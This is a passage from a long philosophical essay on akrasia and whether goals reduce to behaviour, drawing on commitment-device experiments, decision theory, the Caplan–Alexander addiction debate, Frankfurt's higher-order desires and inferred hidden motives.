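so she sensibly asks for fruit, and seven times out of ten she sensibly switches to chocolate. Strack and Taubinsky prove that when people have a single favourite and like other options less the further they are from it, an experiment of this kind can rule out consistent preferences only if the later ranking of some pair of options is *always* the reverse of the earlier one. In Amsterdam the highest rate of switching from fruit in any group was 82 per cent.

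The queasy worker probably doesn't explain what happened in Amsterdam, but the choices alone don't exclude her. Strack and Taubinsky show that prices would help distinguish her from a present-biased person. If she were asked how much she would pay to have fruit instead of chocolate, her answers on the day should average 0.8, the same as her answer a week before. A present-biased person's answers should be lower on the day.

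### Smokers who staked their own money

The office worker would also not want to bind herself. She benefits from being able to choose late, so removing the chocolate would make her worse off. Demand for commitment devices is therefore a more revealing test than switching.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, ran such a test with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank's staff approached people in the street, recruited 2,000 smokers, and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account called CARES. The account paid no interest, and clients could deposit money but not withdraw it. After six months, clients took a urine test for nicotine. A client who passed got everything back, but if the client failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave the money to charity.

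Eighty-three people, or 11 per cent, signed. By the end their balances averaged about 550 pesos (11 dollars), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Anyone who expected to go on smoking, and was content to, would have been giving up this money for nothing.

The staff had asked everyone some questions before mentioning the account. Those who signed and those who declined both smoked about 14 cigarettes a day, so past smoking did not predict who would sign. But 86 per cent of those who signed had said that they wanted to stop at some time in their lives, against 72 per cent of those who declined. Those who signed were also more likely to say that they avoided places that made them want to smoke. A critic of reductionism expects sincere self-reports to predict behaviour in this way, though the effect was modest. Everything the staff recorded about people, including their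 answers, explained only about a tenth of the variation in who signed.

Two thirds of those who signed failed the test. 74 per cent of them had told the staff they would quit within six months, so many had probably underestimated their own weakness, like the man whose fine was too small. Giné and colleagues mention the kinder possibility that these smokers knew how weak they were and used the contract to make one serious attempt at quitting.

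The offer did some good overall. A year after making it, the bank gave surprise tests to everyone it could find. Smokers with the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in the control group, of whom roughly 9 to 15 per cent passed, depending on what one assumes about the people who took no test. But the money may not deserve all the credit. The bank sent a collector every week to most of the clients, and J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* observes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from these visits. Among smokers to whom the bank offered a collector, 12 per cent signed, compared with 4 per cent of the rest. (Karlan was also president of a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman advised it, as both disclosed.)

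### Deadlines and gym visits

The best-known experiments on commitment concern deadlines. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework, though they could have handed everything in at the end. In another study, people had three weeks to find the mistakes in three dull texts. They earned 10 cents for each mistake they found and lost a dollar for each day a text was late. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people given evenly spaced deadlines by the experimenters did best, followed by people who chose their own deadlines, and then people who had only the final one.

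In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 people and double the pay, but did not find the original benefit. Deadlines made no detectable difference to how many mistakes people found, how late they submitted their work or how much they earned. A run with 120 people the year before had given the same result. The replication was not exact, because Ariely no longer had the instructions and the new study took place on a computer. Fewer than half of the participants handed in all three texts, whereas in the original study everybody apparently did.

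But the demand for deadlines did replicate. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did so, typically 12, 8 and 4 days before the final date for the three texts. On the present-bias account, a person who did not expect to procrastinate would gain nothing from setting one and would risk a fine.

Participants who set themselves deadlines may have done so because they thought a good participant would. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested for this in an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. They offered some contracts to go to the gym more often and others to go less often, and nobody could make money from either kind. About half of the people who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. Someone who foresees their own laziness has no reason to commit to fewer visits, so many of these people must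 have accepted for some other reason. Whether someone accepted had little to do with how inconsistent they were over time. When the experimenters made people more aware of such inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, although it should have risen if people wanted them because they foresaw their own failures.

Outside experiments, commitment devices are not very common, which Laibson calls a problem for the theory. He suggests that their drawbacks outweigh the benefits they seem to offer. Blocking the videos is worth at most 2 to the man at his desk, but the software takes time to set up, and on Tuesday a friend may send him a video that he needs to see. *Choice reversal without temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) reports that people often departed from their plans and also wanted to stay flexible, and that present bias was not the only cause. Some people also have no need to bind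 themselves. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) reports that at least half of the participants in a series of experiments on money were consistent over time.

Some people who accept an offer to be bound foresee a lapse, but many are just being agreeable. The smokers are the most convincing case of foresight, because agreeing cost them money for six months. A reductionist who inferred a stable wish to smoke from 14 cigarettes a day would not have expected any of them to sign.

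### Binding oneself is behaviour too

A more careful reductionist will reply that buying the software is part of the man's policy too, so the policy already contains the conflict. On Monday he wants the draft written, so he buys the software, and on Tuesday he wants to watch videos and does so if he can.

The present-bias formula has one fixed weight and its predictions could turn out to be wrong, so using it is different from revising the goal after every choice. It implies that the man would pay up to 2 on Monday to block the videos and up to 1 on Tuesday evening to unblock them. If he foresees this, he will insist on software that costs more than 1 to disable. The formula even implies that he might watch videos on Tuesday while he blocks Wednesday's, because Wednesday's videos are still a delayed reward.

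Under the formula, he has no reason to think on Tuesday evening that he is doing the wrong thing, because by his values at that moment 6 is better than 5. He has changed his mind since Monday, like Holton's runner once he has talked himself out of his resolution. Davidson's akratic agent, by contrast, still judges the alternative better while he acts. A commitment device is therefore good evidence of a conflict between one day and the next, but the critic needs a conflict within a single evening.

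Suppose a fault disables the software on Tuesday at nine. The formula implies that the man will be pleased. A critic would expect him sometimes to be dismayed, and perhaps to report the fault before he gives in. The smokers' deposits are weak evidence for the critic's view. Clients who passed the test had made 21 deposits on average, so they kept tying up cash during weeks when they presumably wanted to smoke. Present-biased people tend to put off such payments, although this is harder to do when the collector is standing at the door.

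### One agent who dislikes temptation

Even Monday's man and Tuesday's man need not disagree. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) described a single agent with unchanging preferences who would still pay to remove an option, because he finds temptation unpleasant. Their agent ranks menus, which are sets of options from which he will choose later. Each option $x$ has a value $u(x)$, which is how good it would be as the only thing on the menu, and a degree of temptation $v(x)$. A menu $A$ is worth

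$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The procrastinator picks the option with the highest sum of value and temptation. His utility is that sum minus the temptation of the most tempting option on the menu, so self-control reduces his utility when he picks something less tempting, but not when he gives in.

Suppose writing has a value of 5 and no temptation, and the videos have a value of 3. A menu containing only writing is then worth 5.

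| Temptation of the videos | What he does when he can do either | Worth of the menu with both | What he would pay to remove the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Watches, since 7 is more than 5 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 2 |
| 1 | Writes, since 5 is more than 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 |

When the temptation is 4, he behaves like the present-biased man who knows his own weakness, and would pay the same price. When it is 1, he would pay to remove videos he would never have watched, whereas a present-biased man who knew he was going to write anyway would pay nothing. An experimenter could therefore try to tell the two models apart by asking people who resist a temptation what they would pay not to face it.

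The smokers' contract can't distinguish between these models because, as Giné and colleagues point out, several kinds of model, including Gul and Pesendorfer's, imply that people who know themselves will want to limit their later choices. Ordinary records of what people do are even less useful. Economists call inferring what people prefer from what they choose *revealed preference*, and *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) finds that it is very hard to say which choices would count against a theory of inconsistent agents if the observer sees only the choices they actually made.

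A reductionist may want to use Gul and Pesendorfer's agent to support his view, since this agent is consistent and never acts against his ranking. But the model contains two numbers for each option. When the temptation is 4, $u$ is higher for writing than for the videos, which explains why the man would pay 2 to be rid of them, but he still watches them once he is at his desk. A critic can say that his goal is $u$ and that temptation stops him from pursuing it. A reductionist can say that his goal is whatever the full formula measures, and that he pursues it perfectly. They agree about what he will do and pay in every situation, so no further data of this kind could decide between them, as a defender of the interpretation view would expect.

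### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described someone who foresees his own failure and has no device to prevent it. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing will prevent him from doing so. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified who will write it.

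Suppose the outcome is worth 10 if he accepts and writes, 5 if he declines, and 0 if he accepts and doesn't write. Jackson and Pargetter held that he ought to decline, because if he accepted, he would in fact not write. They also held that he ought to accept and write, since that is the best thing he is able to do. Their view implies that he ought to accept and write, but that it's false that he ought to accept. Their opponents find this unacceptable. They say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and he can't get out of one duty by announcing that he will neglect another.

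If he isn't certain what he will do and has a probability $p$ of writing the review, accepting is worth $10p$, so he should accept only if $p$ is more than one half. The dispute is about whether he may estimate his own future conduct as he would the weather. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that he sometimes may, because people are imperfect and are responsible for managing themselves, which requires them to take account of how they are likely to go wrong. But White also sees some truth in the complaint that such predictions can be a way of evading responsibility, so he thinks we have to distinguish evasion from coping responsibly with an expected failure.

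According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), predictions and decisions should be based on different reasons. The professor should predict whether he will write the review from evidence, such as the last twenty reviews he promised, but decide whether to write it by considering the merits of writing it. Some philosophers go further. According to Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think that a person can't assign a probability to an action while treating it as a live option, whereas James Joyce and Alan Hájek think that he can. The professor can avoid this problem on the day of the invitation, since he is deliberating about accepting and predicting whether he will write. He can't avoid it if he thinks he can also decide then whether to write.

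A reductionist who has watched the professor put off twenty reviews will infer that he doesn't much care whether reviews get written, and would naturally expect him to accept the next one too, because saying yes is pleasant and requires no work that day. A critic of reductionism would expect him to decline, say that he would have liked to write it, and recommend a colleague. He might also pay for help, since hiring a stern assistant who could guarantee that he would write the review would be worth up to 5 to him. A reductionist could explain all this afterwards by a wish to avoid a bad reputation, and for some professors he would be right. To test that explanation, we could see whether the professor still declines when the editor promises to keep his lateness secret.

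### Choosing the output of one's own algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the theory of artificial agents, proposed functional decision theory in 2017. On this theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of an algorithm and ask which output would have the best results, counting every place where the same algorithm runs. Roughly,

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,V \mid \text{this algorithm outputs } a\,]$$

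where $V$ is the value of what happens. The line stands for supposing that the algorithm has this output and working out what follows, rather than for learning it as a piece of news.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and a second box containing a thousand dollars. It has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The contents are already fixed, so many philosophers advise taking both. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because the prediction depended on what your algorithm does, so if your algorithm takes one box, that box almost certainly contains a million dollars.

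Most people agree that someone who could bind himself beforehand to take one box should do so. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz warns against confusing this with the choice itself, since binding turns your later self into an automaton that no longer decides anything. Similarly, if a man has blocked the videos, he writes on Tuesday, or at least doesn't watch, because of the block and not because he resisted.

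Functional decision theory offers a procrastinator something other than a lock. Suppose that the man can watch videos or write on every evening this week, with the same values as before. For simplicity, count only tonight and tomorrow, as he sees them tonight:

- If he watches on both evenings, he gets 6 + 3 = 9.
- If he writes on both evenings, he gets 5 + 5 = 10.
- If he watches tonight and writes tomorrow, he gets 6 + 5 = 11.

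A procrastinator picks the plan worth 11. Tomorrow he will face the same problem, do the same sum and pick the same plan again, so he will watch on both evenings and get 9. An agent who follows functional decision theory notices that the same algorithm will make tomorrow's decision about the same problem. The plan worth 11 is therefore not available to him, so he writes.

Ainslie reached a similar conclusion through psychology. He thought willpower consists largely of treating tonight's choice as a precedent for all later ones, so that a person's short-term and long-term interests bargain with each other over time. The forum post *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, which summarises his account, adds that this bargaining can go wrong and leave people acting against both.

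Functional decision theory identifies the agent's choice with the output of an algorithm, but it does not reduce the agent's goals to that algorithm. It assumes a value $V$ that the algorithm is meant to serve, and does not derive one from what the algorithm does. It also can't stop the professor from procrastinating. Once he has accepted, writing is worth 10 and not writing 0, so writing is the rational choice under every decision theory. If he still doesn't write, either his values have changed by the time he reaches the desk or something other than his reasoning determines what he does there.

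### Failing to predict oneself, or sharing a skull

These two diagnoses came up in a dispute under the forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points*, whose author was thinking about logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory. The post argues that an agent who models his own thinking well enough in effect decides what he will do when he predicts it. And if he has decided and doesn't suffer from akrasia, he has correctly predicted his next action. It concluded that, for people, "akrasia should not exist, not if you can predict yourself well enough".

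The author added that some predictions about oneself come true because one makes them. A person who believes he is competent may practise and become so, while a person who believes he is not may give up and stay incompetent. The author therefore advised choosing the most productive belief. This advice is risky for Professor Procrastinate. If believing in himself raised his chance of writing the review from zero to 40 per cent, accepting would be worth 4, still less than the 5 he would get by declining.

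Someone replied that a person can know exactly what he will do and still suffer from akrasia if he wishes he would do something else. Another participant proposed that a human being is two agents in one skull. One makes plans and does all the talking, including writing online posts. The other would rather stay in bed, and it controls at least some of what the body does. The talking agent may predict all of this correctly and be unable to stop it. The author answered that your akrasia is part of the world, and that failing to navigate around it is an error of knowledge.

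The professor is a counterexample to the author's original claim. He predicts his own behavior perfectly and knows he will not write, so he declines. That is as well as anyone could manage his akrasia, but he gets 5 where he might have had 10. Better self-knowledge would not get him the other 5, though it would help some of the smokers, who expected to quit and lost their deposits. The author has therefore described a real way people fail, but it is not the only way, and it isn't what philosophers mean by akrasia.

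The two-agent picture fits the professor better, but like Sotala's subagents, it leaves no single agent who both makes the judgement and acts against it. It also understates what the talking agent can do. One participant asked how a correct decision algorithm could turn two agents into one, and got no answer. But the talking agent, who wants to get things done, can affect what happens without merging with the other. He can decline an invitation, buy a ticket he can't return, or hand 50 pesos to a bank while the other is not paying attention.

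## An addict who says he wants to stop

A man has drunk heavily for ten years, and for most of that time he has told people that he wants to stop. Economists normally judge what someone wants by what he chooses and disregard what he says. This rule goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to build a theory of consumers that didn't rely on guesses about how much satisfaction they felt. If someone buys basket $x$ when he could have afforded basket $y$, he reveals that he prefers $x$. Samuelson required only that he be consistent, so that he never buys $y$ on another day when he could have had $x$. The drinker meets this requirement because every evening he could stay sober with his family, and he drinks instead.

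Amartya Sen objected in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" that, on this definition, a consistent person can hardly help pursuing his own advantage. Whether he is an egoist or a saint, whatever he chooses counts as what he prefers, and economists then treat his preferences as a measure of his welfare. In Sen's story, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is upset when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got.

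By Samuelson's rule, the second boy is right. But the first would probably have taken the small apple out of politeness, and his anger suggests he liked the large one better. Sen concluded that a single ranking can't represent everything that matters about a person's motives. He suggested adding rankings of rankings, in which someone compares the preferences he acts on with others he might have had. The drinker seems to make this kind of comparison when he says he wishes he didn't want to drink.

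### Stopping at gunpoint

Economists who apply their theory to nearly everything still tend to make an exception for the mentally ill, which Bryan Caplan thinks is mostly a mistake. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), he uses consumer theory's distinction between constraints, which limit what a person can do, and preferences, which are about what he wants to do. Flu is mostly a constraint, since a person with flu can't walk as far or as fast. Caplan classes alcoholism as an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, because a heavy drinker can still choose otherwise. He thinks drinkers express regret because it is "an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions". In a 2018 Econlib post, he compared "I can't stop drinking" to "I can't come to your party", which usually means the speaker would rather do something else.

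Caplan proposes the Gun-to-the-Head Test for doubtful cases. If the drinker would stop when someone pointed a gun at him, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. A paralysed man would not move even at gunpoint, because he can't. Caplan also cites evidence that people respond to milder incentives. They buy less of hard drugs when the price rises, and many heavy users will abstain if a treatment programme pays them a moderate sum. He adds in a note that a drinker's failure to stop at gunpoint would be less conclusive, because someone who ranked drink above everything else would choose to die even though he could stop.

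Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote about the blue-minimising robot, describes in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015) a man who stops drinking and goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After one very bad day he binges, and he is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. He survives and goes back to his meetings. If he preferred to drink and only pretended to regret it, he went to absurd lengths to cover up one night for which few people would have blamed him.

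Caplan took more than four years to reply to Alexander, but in the meantime he conceded, in a 2019 post on Econlib, that many alcoholics would press a button that eliminated their craving. He called this a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, much like Sen's ranking of rankings. Given the cravings they actually have, he said, they still prefer to drink. In his eventual reply, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, he said that people often feel remorse without being ill, and gave the example of Judas, who betrayed Jesus and then hanged himself. This is a fair reply about illness, the main subject of their debate. But Caplan thereby concedes that the remorse can be genuine, and the argument against reductionism requires the drinker to be sincere, whether or not he is ill.

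Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replied that the test would also count many physical illnesses as preferences. Someone with a migraine lies in a dark room but would go to a loud party at gunpoint, so by Caplan's reasoning she prefers lying in the dark. Alexander thinks we need to distinguish *goals*, which are preferences a person wants to have, from *urges*, which are preferences a person would rather not have. The migraine gives her an urge to stay in the dark and keeps her from her goal of going to her child's wedding.

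### Ability, preference or incentives

Alexander explains the effect of the gun with a model based on research on lampreys. In this model, different parts of the brain support different plans, and the brain carries out the plan with the strongest support. He illustrates this with made-up numbers for an imaginary drinker named Bryan.

| What has happened | Strength of staying sober | Strength of drinking | What he does |
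|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes naltrexone, a drug that weakens the urge, and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| A therapist has him picture his family, and his boss threatens to fire him | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| He stakes $20,000 on a sober year and reads a book on self-control | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
| A friend dies, and he stops going to the meetings | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

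Let $g$ be the strength of his goal of staying sober, $u$ the strength of his urge to drink, and $T$ the strength of a threat. He stays sober when

$$g + T > u$$

If a threat works, we can therefore conclude only that $T$ is greater than $u - g$. At the start this difference is 100, so a threat of 101 would be enough. Now imagine a drinker who has no wish to be sober, with $g = 0$ and $u = 100$. He would also stop for a threat of 101, but not for one below 100. Even if we found the exact threat at which each man stops, we couldn't tell which of them already wanted to stop.

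The test is better evidence about ability. A drinker who puts down his glass at gunpoint was not in the position of the paralysed man. But Alexander's last reply in the exchange, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (2023), argues that no sharp line separates what a person won't do from what he can't. Alexander usually tires and stops running after 5 kilometres. If a demon threatened to kill him, he might manage 6, then 7, and with a still worse threat 7.1, but not 7.2. The last stretch he managed would be hard for the same reason that the next would be impossible. He also always feels able to hold his breath for one more second, yet nothing could make him hold it for three minutes. A drinker may likewise be able to refuse any particular drink but not every drink for a year. Payments for abstinence are better evidence about this than a gun because they can continue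 for much longer.

They also raise a problem for Caplan, who says that a typical alcoholic values drink more than his family. If the same man would give up drink for a moderate payment, he seems to value the payment more than his family, which is hard to believe. Caplan could reply that tonight's drink would certainly cost the man his payment but would harm his family only a little. That is probably true, but then his drinking tonight shows only that he prefers one drink to a small additional risk to his family, not how he ranks a life of drinking against a life with them.

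The test most directly measures whether someone responds to incentives, which may not show what he wants. One of Caplan's readers imagined a brain that controls a robot in a maze and can escape only by turning right. The brain always signals right, but the robot obeys only 30 per cent of the time. Flashing lights at the junctions raise this to 50 per cent, though the brain wanted to leave just as much before they were installed. Another reader, who had worked in a psychiatric hospital, described a severely depressed patient who wanted to go home. The doctor agreed to a discharge once the patient could hold a conversation without crying, and it took several more days before the patient could do so for fifteen minutes.

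Another reader, on Econlib (2006), suggested that people might all have similar antisocial desires and differ only in how well they can repress them. This fits the evidence on prices and threats about as well as Caplan's theory does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Caplan thinks the addict's reward function is unusual, while the reader suggests that the addict's planner is.

If the test does show that a drinker could have stopped, this is awkward for a reductionist. A reductionist can most easily explain away an apparent case of akrasia by saying that the person was compelled, but Caplan has argued that most addicts are not. A drinker who can stop, and judges all evening that he should, but pours another glass meets Davidson's conditions for akrasia. Caplan holds that anyone who does something either wanted to do it or had to, so he has no separate category for this drinker, and his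 two categories leave out the drinker's judgement that it would be better not to drink.

### Two buttons

In 2011, in the same series of posts as the blue-minimising robot, Alexander proposed a different way of finding out what someone wants. A dieter is tempted by a cookie in front of him. Suppose there were no cookie, but he could press a red button to teleport one from a shop into his stomach. Alexander said that in the dieter's place he would feel no urge to press it, but would gladly press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he wouldn't be upset later about missing it.

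A child who wants to be an astronaut would make the opposite choices. He would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed his ambition, because without it he would never go into space. If someone distracted him until he missed the application deadline, he would be angry afterwards.

In these examples, a goal steers a person towards an outcome across changes of context, while an urge depends on a cue and disappears when the cue does. The dieter's urge is like the robot's response to blue. This distinction is a better test than the gun for our two drinkers, since the miserable one would press a button to remove his craving and the contented one wouldn't.

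One difficulty is that the answer depends on how we describe the outcome. Perhaps the dieter ignores the red button because he wants to taste a cookie and gains nothing from having one in his stomach. He might be much more tempted by a button that gave him the taste without the calories.

Another is that the two buttons test different things, and their results needn't go together.

| The desire | Would he press a button that delivers the outcome? | Would he press a button that removes the desire? |
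|---|---|---|
| A child's wish to be an astronaut | Yes | No |
| A dieter's urge for a cookie | No | Yes |
| A gay man's wish for a male partner, in an intolerant town in 1960 | Yes | Perhaps |
| A climber's wish to climb a mountain | No, if it just puts him on the summit | No |
| An addict's craving for his drug | Often yes | Often yes |

Caplan guessed that most gay people in 1960 would have pressed a button to make themselves straight. Yet people planned their lives around these desires and took great risks for them, which made the desires very different from an urge for a cookie. One of his readers pointed out that a man who would have pressed the button would have been happy to stay gay if he had moved somewhere that accepted him. He wanted to be rid of the desire because of what other people would do to him. An ambition can be unwelcome for a similar reason. If the would-be astronaut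 learns as an adult that his eyesight rules him out, he may be glad to lose a goal he has pursued for twenty years. Alexander acknowledged in 2020 that his distinction between goals and urges has awkward consequences of this kind, and that he had no perfect solution.

The two buttons also differ for addicts. Someone who needs a drug may cross a city to find it, borrow money under false pretences and remember every dealer who has helped him. He is steering towards an outcome across changes of context, which a cookie on a table doesn't usually make people do. Alexander's own best example is Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes constant, extreme hunger. Children with it have memorised credit-card numbers to order food secretly, and have used a drill to take the door off a locked refrigerator. By the criterion of steering, such a craving is a goal, even if the person desperately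 wants to be rid of it.

An addict who cared only about getting his drug would refuse to press the button that removes his craving, since he would end up with less of the drug. If he presses it, he must want something else more at that moment. Pressing the button would still show that he has a second goal, but it wouldn't show that the craving isn't a goal too.

An addict can only tell us what he would do with an imaginary button, and a reductionist who already discounts his words has no reason to believe this answer either. Naltrexone is about as close to a real button as the drinker can get. If he takes it every morning with nobody watching, that is much better evidence that he wants to stop than his answer about the imaginary button.

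### Which desire he wants to act on

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" gives the best-known account of what might separate our two drinkers. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, which are a person's desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

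The difference is clearest in his example of a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would understand them better if he knew what craving the drug was like. He wants to have the craving but doesn't want to act on it, and he may take steps to make sure he can't. So he has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favour.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire. He tries everything he can think of to resist and always fails. The willing addict has the same physical addiction but is delighted with it, and if it weakened, he would do what he could to restore it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

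All three take the drug whenever the craving comes, so by Samuelson's rule they have the same preference. Frankfurt thought that, in an important sense, a force other than his own moved the unwilling addict against his will. If so, the addict has a goal that his behaviour fails to express, which is the kind of case critics of reductionism want. But Frankfurt stipulated that the craving was irresistible, which makes this a case of compulsion. Akrasia requires a craving the man could resist, and then it is harder to say that something other than himself moved him.

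Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If a man wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the second desire to win, he has three desires, and nothing about the third makes it more his own than the others. He could also be indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins, as the wanton is with first-order desires. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one of his desires. Watson replied that this is arbitrary unless we can say why the decision counts for more than another desire, and that if a person can simply identify with a desire, he could do so with a first-order one.

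This is a strong objection to the idea that a desire represents the real person because it is about another desire. The drinker's wish to lose his craving may also depend on his first-order desires. If he loves his family and sees that drinking is driving them away, he has an ordinary reason to want the craving gone. Watson thought that such a man's values distinguish him, and that people mostly value courses of action and ways of living, not desires. But this brings back the question Arpaly's remark raised about Huckleberry Finn, whether a judgement about what is best is a goal or just another belief.

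Caplan could also use Watson's objection. He wrote in 2019 that "you still are the preferences you really have", which treats a meta-preference as a wish that doesn't change who the drinker is. But if a second-order desire has no special authority because it is only one more desire, as Watson argues, then the craving has no special authority either.

### What the addict will say and do

On the simplest reductionist account, which Caplan gave in 2006, addicts express regret to avoid punishment. If so, they should express it most to people who can punish them, and much less to strangers or in a private diary. They should have little interest in effective treatment unless someone makes them take it. Their drinking should depend on the price of alcohol, and their earlier statements shouldn't help predict how much they drink.

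A critic who takes the addict at his word expects him to say much the same thing to everyone, including people who have no power over him. The critic also expects him to drink often, but to take the naltrexone even when he is alone, and sometimes to return to treatment after a relapse without any pressure. Alexander estimates that about 95 per cent of people who see a psychiatrist outside hospital do so by their own choice, though this figure covers all psychiatric patients, not just addicts, and some of them presumably have a husband or wife who insisted. Caplan thinks that if conflicts within a person mattered much in practice, stickK.com, a website that sells commitment contracts, "would be a tech giant, rather than a rounding error". He has a reasonable point about how common such conflicts are, but the smokers who staked their own deposits show that some people will risk money to act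 on them.

Caplan's 2019 account is harder to test against the critic's. Once he grants that an alcoholic may sincerely want to lose his craving, he can expect everything the critic expects, including the naltrexone. They can agree that the man would stop at gunpoint and would press the button, and still disagree about which of these facts shows what he wants.

Both are facts about what the man would do in situations he may never face, so both belong to his policy. Neither test involves examining his algorithm. Alexander accuses Caplan of behaviourism, the view that psychology should deal only in behaviour, and says that a migraine is pain, not a habit of lying in the dark. Caplan had already rejected the label in 2010, saying it fits people who can't imagine that anyone really wants to do weird things. But even the pain would affect what someone did in the right experiment. Someone with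 a migraine would press a button that stopped the pain and then go to the wedding, while someone who just liked dark rooms would stay where she was.

Frankfurt's two addicts take the drug equally often, but they also have different policies. If the addiction faded, the willing addict would try to restore it, while the unwilling one would celebrate. Such tests would miss the difference only if the unwilling addict hated his craving but would never say so, seek treatment or press the button, whatever the circumstances. Frankfurt's definition would still count him as unwilling, but his hatred would affect his behavior no more than the score for writing affects a program that computes it and then erases it.

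## A person who sincerely denies a motive his conduct serves

The drinker says he has a goal but, most evenings, acts as though he didn't. Other people act as though they have a goal that they deny having. Imagine a man who gives generously to his local museum, which prints the names of its donors. He has never given anonymously. He joins the committees whose members make speeches, but is always busy when chairs need stacking. If a friend suggests that he enjoys being admired, he is hurt and says he cares only about the museum. He believes this, and would write the same thing in a private diary.

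This is akrasia in reverse, because the donor disowns a goal that his conduct seems to express. A reductionist may find the case easy, since he can say the donor wants status because that is what his algorithm gets him. The critics can accept the case too, since their view allows that people are unaware of some of their goals. But it threatens their evidence, because if the donor can be sincere and wrong about what he wants, so can the man who says he wants to write.

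### Motives inferred from conduct

In "Algorithmic Intent", a 2020 LessWrong essay, Zack M. Davis argues that we can infer what people intend from what their conduct achieves, whatever they say they intend. He models this on an argument about consciousness. Something must cause people to talk about having experiences, so whatever consciousness turns out to be, it is among the causes of that talk. Likewise, if someone keeps choosing actions whose results rank high by some recognisable standard, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing in him were selecting them. Davis calls this selection "algorithmic intent", which need not be conscious.

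He contrasts a mistake in arithmetic with a loss of temper. Someone who adds 143 and 28 and gets 161 has forgotten to carry the one. He will correct the sum if you point this out, and nobody could have predicted the error from what he wanted. A father who has resolved to talk calmly with his teenage son also goes wrong when he loses his temper and makes threats. But he tends to lose it just when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants, and threats are a way of getting it.

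This doesn't yet show that the father's anger aims at anything. Frustration might make him shout as a reflex, much as blue makes Alexander's robot fire. We could test this by looking at what he does when shouting would have bad consequences for him. If his boss frustrates him just as much but he never loses control at work, the likely results of shouting help to explain when he shouts.

Davis also uses a test from Alex Flint's work on optimising systems, which checks whether a system restores its result after a disturbance. If someone scrambles a shelf of books while the woman sorting them is out of the room, she will sort them again when she returns, whereas a sorting program generally wouldn't detect the change. The donor could be tested in the same way if the museum stopped printing names. If he then starts giving to the hospital instead, which engraves its donors' names on a wall, there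 is good reason to believe his friend. If he goes on giving to the museum as before, the friend was probably wrong, however much admiration the earlier gifts brought him.

The economist Robin Hanson applies similar reasoning to much of everyday life, arguing that the motives behind people's decisions often differ from the high-minded ones they profess to others and even to themselves. In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson and Kevin Simler discuss how primates comb dirt and parasites out of one another's fur. The animals spend longer on this than hygiene requires, and the time a species spends depends on the size of its social groups, not on how much hair it has. These facts make more sense if grooming also serves a social purpose, as a sign of trust that is credible because it takes time.

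People may be unaware of such motives because being unaware benefits them. The donor would win less admiration if others thought he was after it, and it is easier to believe one's own story than to keep track of both the truth and a lie. Davis doesn't think this requires a planner inside the donor arranging the deception, since different parts of a mind may work against each other. In his example, someone found a loophole in an online game, told their teammates not to mention it to the administrators, and was later outraged when the administrators called it cheating. The player remembered only afterwards that they had asked for silence, which made little sense unless they had known the administrators would object.

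Almost anything a person does affects his status somehow, so the claim that he is secretly seeking status is especially easy to revise to fit what he does. If a donor starts giving anonymously, a determined cynic can say that the donor hopes word will get out.

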